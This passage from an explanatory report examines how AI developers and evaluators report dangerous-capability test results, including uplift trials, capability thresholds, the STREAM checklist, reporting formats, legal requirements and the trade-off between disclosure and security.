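The cause of the current speed-up is also uncertain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra 14 points a year, Anthropic would have gained about 18 points a year without AI. Its progress would then be 1.9 times as fast as before, but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. A headline about how much AI is speeding up AI research could truthfully use either number.

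Outsiders can't do much to narrow these ranges, because METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. Bot Mutiny lists what Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers knew that important evidence was missing. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

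Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the speed-up is much harder to see from public models alone. Someone looking only at those could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The results of unreleased models make that explanation less likely. Outsiders can therefore hardly estimate closeness to this threshold unless a developer shares internal results.

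Early news coverage dropped some of METR's caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by stating that the company is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was about well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3x or 3x.

In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

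The policy allows this, since the threshold covers expected progress as well as observed progress. Counting expected progress also lets a company act before the danger arrives. But a reader who saw only that both companies had "met" a threshold would miss that the word meant quite different things. For Astra, OpenAI had watched its model find and exploit unknown flaws, while Anthropic was making a forecast that no test of its current models could disprove.

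### Numerical limits for a biological trial

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an uplift study in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used only the internet, while others could also use one of the models with its safeguards removed. Anthropic decided that an uplift of 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

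Experts scored the plans. People without AI averaged 25%, those with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The uplift was 1.7 times for Sonnet 4 and about 2.5 times for Opus 4, both under the lower limit.

Anthropic nevertheless released Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the biological threshold, but unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out. The trial was one part of the evidence, and its result was close to the limit. With 25% as the baseline, an uplift of 2.8 times would be a score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's average. The groups had about ten people each, so one participant scoring 90% instead of 20% could have raised the average by that much.

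A more basic problem was that no model could have reached the upper limit, an uplift of 5 times. If people without AI average 25%, the uplift is only 4 times even when everyone in the assisted group writes a perfect plan. A limit on a ratio can be reached only if the baseline is low enough, and a developer can't be sure of that before the trial. Anthropic could have avoided this by also setting a limit on the assisted group's score.

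These limits were still useful because they committed Anthropic to an interpretation before it saw the results. Outsiders could compare the results with the limits and see that the company chose to be more cautious than the trial alone required.

Anthropic has since moved toward written arguments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy linked each level of capability to required safeguards and promised a pause in development if the company couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current biological threshold describes who a model could help and what they could do, but it gives no uplift ratio. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues from all its evidence that the risk is low or that its safeguards are adequate. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds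 for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

A written argument can include evidence that a single ratio leaves out, such as whether participants could carry out their plans. But a written argument also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a developer has quietly become more willing to accept risk.

### Why so few thresholds are numbers

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how specific such commitments were across the industry in December 2025. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with a range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

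Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a number or precise description that would make them measurable. This suggests that numerical limits like those in the Claude 4 trial were unusual, although the scores don't count how many thresholds contain a number. Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. Such wording makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken a commitment.

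The assessment measures what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. A low score also doesn't mean that the missing commitments would be easy to make. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so many of the gaps weren't due to unsolved technical problems.

The best practices scored lowest on risk analysis, with a combined 39%, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries but may have to invent ways of analysing the risks of AI. This fits developers' explanation that they avoid fixed scores because the science of testing isn't good enough yet. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes Anthropic's admission that its earlier thresholds were "far more ambiguous"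 than it expected.

That is a good reason not to let one benchmark decide everything, especially when a new model can saturate it within months, but it is a weaker reason for having no numbers at all. A developer could publish the score at which it currently expects to be worried, explain why, and change it openly when the test stops being useful. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that if a company states its risk tolerances explicitly, others can see when it weakens them.

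Thresholds stated as numbers still need clear definitions. Anthropic's research threshold referred to a doubling, but in April 2026 it had to clarify what the doubling meant after readers found the wording unclear.

### Early-warning thresholds

Some developers set a second, lower threshold and look more closely at models that reach it. Google calls these alert thresholds. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one hacking capability but not the critical level. Google thought a new version might reach the critical level within the next few months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. This kind of report is much more informative than saying only that a model is "approaching" a threshold, because readers learn which threshold the model has reached, which it hasn't, and roughly how soon that could change.

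METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that applies the same idea to companies whose models are well behind the best. Such a company runs a few cheap benchmarks and sets a "pre-hazard threshold" on each, well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. If a model reaches any of these thresholds, the company must start much more thorough testing.

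METR leaves the numbers for each company to fill in, but it lists some scores for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, experts averaged 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. If a company set its threshold at 20%, a model that scored 21%, about 55% of the expert average, would trigger the thorough tests, because the company could no longer use the quicker test to justify skipping them. False alarms at this stage mostly waste testing time, so a company can set the threshold low.

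For companies with more advanced models, the template suggests publishing two scores for the same dangerous capability. The first is the "early warning threshold", and the company is confident that a model scoring below it lacks the capability. The second, the "hazardous capability indicator", is the company's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. If these are 30% and 70% and a model scores 50%, the company can no longer rule out the capability from this test, but the score is lower than it would expect from a model with the capability. Reporting all three numbers would give readers most of what they need to interpret the 50%.

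The template also requires a new round of thorough tests at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods) as the last one tested. An early-warning score is useful only if some models still fail to reach it. Even some of the hardest available tasks can't put an upper limit on the abilities of the strongest models, as METR found with Mythos 5.

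### What the law requires

Governments have started to require some of this reporting. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show they comply by signing the EU's code of practice. Signatories have to give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each new model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable.

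The code comes closer than most company frameworks to requiring developers to report how far a model is from a threshold. Signatories have to define measurable risk levels in terms of capabilities, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached, and estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest level their models have reached. They also have to allow for a safety margin. But the full reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

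California's law, SB 53, puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess capability thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, its results and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, is due to take effect in January 2027.

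Neither the EU code nor California's law prescribes a score or a standard phrase for reporting how close a model is to a threshold. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer with precise thresholds may therefore take on more legal risk than one that promises only to respond "as appropriate".

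## How should partial progress be reported and read?

The most detailed proposal for reporting dangerous capability tests is a checklist called STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. Eight researchers, mostly from METR, SecureBio and GovAI, published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability but not uplift studies or red-teaming.

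### The STREAM checklist

The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test concerns, how testers built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's performance, the results, the baseline, and the developer's interpretation. A developer gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum.

The most useful criterion for reporting partial scores is that a developer should state which scores would rule danger in or out, and whether it chose them before or after the test. In the paper's invented example, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test. The developer registers in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence that its model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that it can, and would lead to further testing. Readers then know how to interpret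 a score of 55% or 65%, and the developer can't move the threshold after the test to just above its model's score.

Developers should also describe their elicitation, including prompts, tools and compute limits, and give uncertainty ranges and the number of runs. In another invented example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, but its best run scores 68.8%. The best run matters because an attacker may need only one good answer.

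A developer that uses a human baseline should report who the experts were, how many took part, and how much time and which tools they had. A developer without one should explain why and offer another comparison, such as with a more capable model. But comparisons with other models can hide a gradual rise in danger, since each new model may look unremarkable next to the last.

The developer should then say what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The example developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise its risk rating if the model meets three of five conditions. One is beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks, and another is raising novices' results by 30 percentage points.

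The checklist also calls for a forecast of how much the model could improve through better elicitation over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the developer plans to release the weights. For full credit, the developer must also predict roughly when a model in the same family might reach the next important threshold.

Some of the paper's sample wording would still mislead readers. One example describes a model as "approaching but not yet exceeding human expert levels on most dimensions", which doesn't show how close it is. Another predicts that the next model will improve "1.5x". If that refers to the score, a model at 47.3% would rise to 71%, but a model at 70% would have to reach 105%.

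STREAM also measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test.

### How real reports compare

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate the checklist and were among the most detailed of their time.

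The 28 criteria come to 23 when alternatives, such as human and automatic grading, count as one. At least one company met the minimum for 16 of the 23 on at least one test, but no company did so consistently. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19.

None of the companies met the other seven criteria even partly. They gave no sample questions, no full account of their elicitation and no concrete results that would have changed their conclusions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti judged the companies against a checklist that all three had helped write, though they sent the companies their assessments for comment. The assessments also covered three reports from one spring, so they can't show how developers report today.

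A missing detail can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, which requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but a note that the easier version might be saturated would have helped.

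Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test than the one Gemini took.

### Beyond chemistry and biology

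The checklist's creators thought it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking, but nobody appears to have published a hacking version. Other groups have filled part of the gap. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* is a guide to reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, and is meant to satisfy three sets of regulations at once. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for independent testers, and has added its own principles.

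The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclose about their tests. It notes that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 focused on biology and did not cover chemical risk. A developer can therefore give a verdict on "chemical and biological weapons" without having tested for both.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader public database, with over 100,000 results from 635 benchmarks, mostly of ordinary abilities, and separate views for researchers and policy readers. At least one setting needed to reproduce the result is missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% about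 half the time. A small difference between two published scores may therefore come from the testers rather than the models.

In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union also published guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends baselines but does not cover how to interpret results, which is where most problems with partial scores begin.

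### Five formats compared

| Format | What readers learn | What it can hide | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of expert performance | How the model's score compares with particular people's | Which tasks the model solved | Reading 40% as 40% of the way to danger |
| Milestone score with end-to-end success | How far the model gets and how often it finishes | How hard the remaining steps are | Taking "never finishes" for a lasting limit |
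| Results by difficulty band | Where the model starts to fail | Whether the tasks resemble real targets | Treating the bands as equal steps |
| Time horizon | How long a task the model completes at a stated success rate | Ability at other kinds of work | Thinking the model can work alone for that long |
| Threshold verdict with stated confidence | What the developer concluded and how sure it is | The evidence, and how far away a model below the threshold is | Treating all models below the threshold as equally safe |

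A percentage of expert performance is the weakest of these formats for judging danger. It also tends to describe the tests that are easiest to compare with people. In its summary for GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported that the model exceeded all expert scores on knowledge tests, and that its results on longer practical tasks were strong but "less conclusive". A headline about beating experts would leave out the practical tasks, which are closer to what an attacker would do.

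For multi-step attacks, a tester should publish the milestone score and end-to-end successes together, as counts. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate is about 11% to 60%. A reader can guess from "3 of 10" that the estimate is rough, whereas "30%" could come from a thousand attempts. The tester should also describe where the model stops, since repeated failure at one step suggests a different risk from general unreliability.

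Results by difficulty band contain more information than an average, but someone usually wants to reduce them to one level. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a method in which the tester chooses a success rate in advance, such as 10%, plots the actual success rate at each level of difficulty, and reports the difficulty at which the curve falls to the chosen rate. Irregular acknowledges that this loses nuance but argues that decision-makers often need one number.

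How much information a reported level loses depends on the success rate required to reach it. On the hacking challenges described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy band, 15% of the medium, 17% of the hard and none of the elite. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30%, 39% and none. If the required rate is 10%, both models are at the "hard" level, although Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges. At 20%, Astra is still at "hard" but Sol doesn't reach "easy". At 35%, Astra passes the easy and hard bands but not the medium one, so its level is unclear. A tester who reports a level should therefore publish the success rates next to it.

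A developer's verdict can separate the strength of the evidence from the decision. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it was taking a precautionary approach. Readers can tell from this that the safeguards are a precaution rather than a response to a proven danger, but not whether OpenAI thought the chance of that danger was 5% or 60%. A rough probability would be more informative, if the developer labels it as a judgment.

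### One number, a verdict or the whole record?

A single number is easy to remember and compare, so it can draw public attention to a trend that people would miss in a long report. METR's time horizon did this. But whoever chooses the number strongly influences what people conclude. Witkin argues that METR's graph would have had much less impact if METR had instead publicized its results on the messier, more realistic half of its tasks.

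The conditions behind a number can also change without readers noticing. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* examines a table in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that compares several models' scores on a programming test, and concludes that only the scores of two older Claude models are comparable. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping the conditions constant and using the number only for comparisons over time, as AISI does with its token cap. Such a number still can't show how close a model is to a threshold.

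An official may prefer to see only the developer's verdict. Most officials can't judge whether a score of 47.3% on a virology test is dangerous, but "we can't rule out the ability, so we have added safeguards" answers their question. The developer also knows more about its model and tests than anyone else. But it has a commercial interest in the verdict, and outsiders can't check a verdict without the evidence behind it.

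Checking is harder still when a framework doesn't connect its thresholds to tests. Stelling and colleagues criticised Anthropic for this, arguing that indicators of risk should correspond to the tests a company runs. An independent body with full access could check the verdict instead, as METR did for Anthropic's research threshold. That makes verdicts more trustworthy, but if each one says only that a model is "below the threshold", readers get no warning before a model crosses it.

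Full structured reports let other specialists find mistakes and notice a trend before the developer announces a verdict. Few officials will read the reports, but officials can still benefit because advisers, journalists and rival companies can read them and point out problems. The reports also take time to write, and developers might fill in every field without improving the tests. STREAM includes a three-page template to limit the work, and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

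These formats work best together, with the verdict first, then one or two supporting results, and the full record available to anyone who wants to check. This fits the consensus described in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members of the international network agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings, but not at the expense of technical detail. They could not agree on how flexible report templates should be.

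### A model sentence

AISI has shown how to state a result with its most important conditions. In explaining one time horizon, it estimates that in its own testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks are "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite".

Each part prevents a particular misreading. The success rate means readers should expect one failure in five. The wording makes clear that the 16 minutes are the experts' working time, not the model's. The token limit shows that AISI measured performance on a fixed budget, which someone else could exceed. The final condition limits the claim to self-contained exercises, so the claim doesn't cover a company network with a security team.

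The word "estimate" matters too, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgment for the rest. AISI could improve the sentence by adding an uncertainty range and noting that a higher token limit would probably lengthen the horizon. It explains both points elsewhere in the article, but many people will see only the sentence.

### Rewriting "40% of expert performance"

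Consider again the imaginary model that solved 20 of 100 biology tasks, while experts averaged 50. An adviser could describe it to an official like this, with the missing details invented:

> The developer puts the chance that its new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon at about 15%. It cannot rule this ability out, and it will release the model only with stronger safeguards. The model solved 20 of 100 laboratory planning tasks, while 20 specialists working alone averaged 50. Before the test, the developer decided that a score below 10 would rule the ability out and a score above 40 would be strong evidence for it. The model failed all five tasks about the stage where novices most often get stuck, but nobody tested whether it helps people at a laboratory bench. The testers switched off the model's safeguards and spent up to $50 per task, and an attacker who spent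 more might get further. The next model, due in six months, will probably score between 25 and 50.

The paragraph opens with the conclusion and the decision, in case the official reads no further. It no longer includes "40% of expert performance", because dividing 20 by 50 adds no information and could lead the official to picture a model 40% of the way to a weapon.

Unlike "cannot rule out", the 15% figure shows how worried the developer is. The figure is a judgment, so another expert might say 5% or 30%, but it gives the official something to weigh against the cost of safeguards.

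Giving the scores as counts shows the official how large the test was and who took it. A longer briefing could add that the model would probably solve between 13% and 29% of other similar tasks.

A score of 20 falls between 10 and 40, so it is too high to be reassuring and too low to be strong evidence of danger. Although 20 is a third of the way from 10 to 40, this doesn't mean the model is a third of the way from safe to dangerous.

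The five failed tasks are good news but not very strong evidence, because a model able to solve 30% of such tasks would still fail all five about 17% of the time. The official also needs to know that the test took place on a computer, since help that looks good on screen may be either more or less useful in the lab than it seems.

The official can use the sentence about testing conditions to judge which way the score is likely to be wrong. Refusals probably didn't lower it, because the safeguards were off, but an attacker with a budget above the $50 limit could still do better than the score suggests.

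The forecast gives the official a reason to prepare now. Its range includes scores above 40, so the next model could produce strong evidence of the ability within six months. If the developer had forecast a score between 18 and 22, the official could reasonably have given the matter less attention.

### Questions to ask about a bare figure

Often only the 40% is available. A reader can then look for answers to these questions, or put them to the developer:

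- What is the 40% a percentage of? It could be the experts' average score, the number of experts the model outscored or the share of steps it completed.
- Who were the experts? A score against hurried students means much less than one against specialists with a full day and their usual tools.
- Does the test include the step that now stops attackers, and did the model pass it?
- How many tasks and attempts does the figure cover? ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, gives the example of a model that scores 83% on 100 questions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87% may be no better.
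- Were the safeguards on, and how much computation did the model have?
- Did earlier models take the same version of the test under the same conditions? If not, a rise or a plateau may come from the test, as with o3 in virology.
- What score would have worried the developer, and did it decide this before seeing the result?
- Who ran the test, and who paid for it?
- What did the developer do afterwards? New safeguards suggest that it took the result more seriously than a modest percentage might imply.

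Without any answers, a reader can conclude only that the model probably has some of the skills in the test, and that better elicitation might reveal more. The figure alone is not evidence that the threshold is near or far.

### Objections to careful reporting

People who repeat a carefully worded result may drop its caveats. Thomas Kwa of METR told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that he expected hype to strip the caveats from METR's results. Testers can't prevent this entirely, but they can write a main clause that would still be true if a journalist quoted nothing else. "The model reaches 40% of expert performance" doesn't meet that standard because its meaning depends on everything left out. "The model got halfway through the attack but never finished it" is better because a journalist would have to cut the sentence in two to remove the qualification, while a caveat at the bottom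 of a page is much easier to leave out.

Frequent warnings could also make people stop paying attention, as research on tornado alarms suggests. If a developer writes "cannot rule out" about six models in a row, readers may not notice when the evidence behind the phrase becomes much stronger. Dropping the phrase while it is still accurate would be worse, but the developer could add what has changed, for example that its estimate of the chance has risen from 5% to 30%, or that the model has passed a step that stopped its predecessor. It could also report routine results separately and issue warnings only when readers should act differently.

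The objection that detail can help attackers applies more to some details than to others. The number of questions, the experts' qualifications and the confidence interval are of little use to a criminal. A working method for getting round safeguards would be useful, and so would a full breakdown of an attack that shows the one step where a model gets stuck, because an attacker would then know which kind of specialist to recruit. The public version could say that one bottleneck remains and that a skilled person could get past it, without naming the step.

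ISED recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more of the sensitive material, and developers get the detailed findings they need to fix their models. Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report without losing credit if an independent party has seen them and confirms the relevant facts. The developer can also publish a sample question with the pathogen's name removed, which still shows how difficult the task is.

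Withholding information can protect the public from attackers or spare a company embarrassment, and readers can't tell which from the omission alone. A developer that withholds information should therefore say what kind it is and who has checked it. If nobody outside the company has checked it, readers should put less weight on the company's conclusion.
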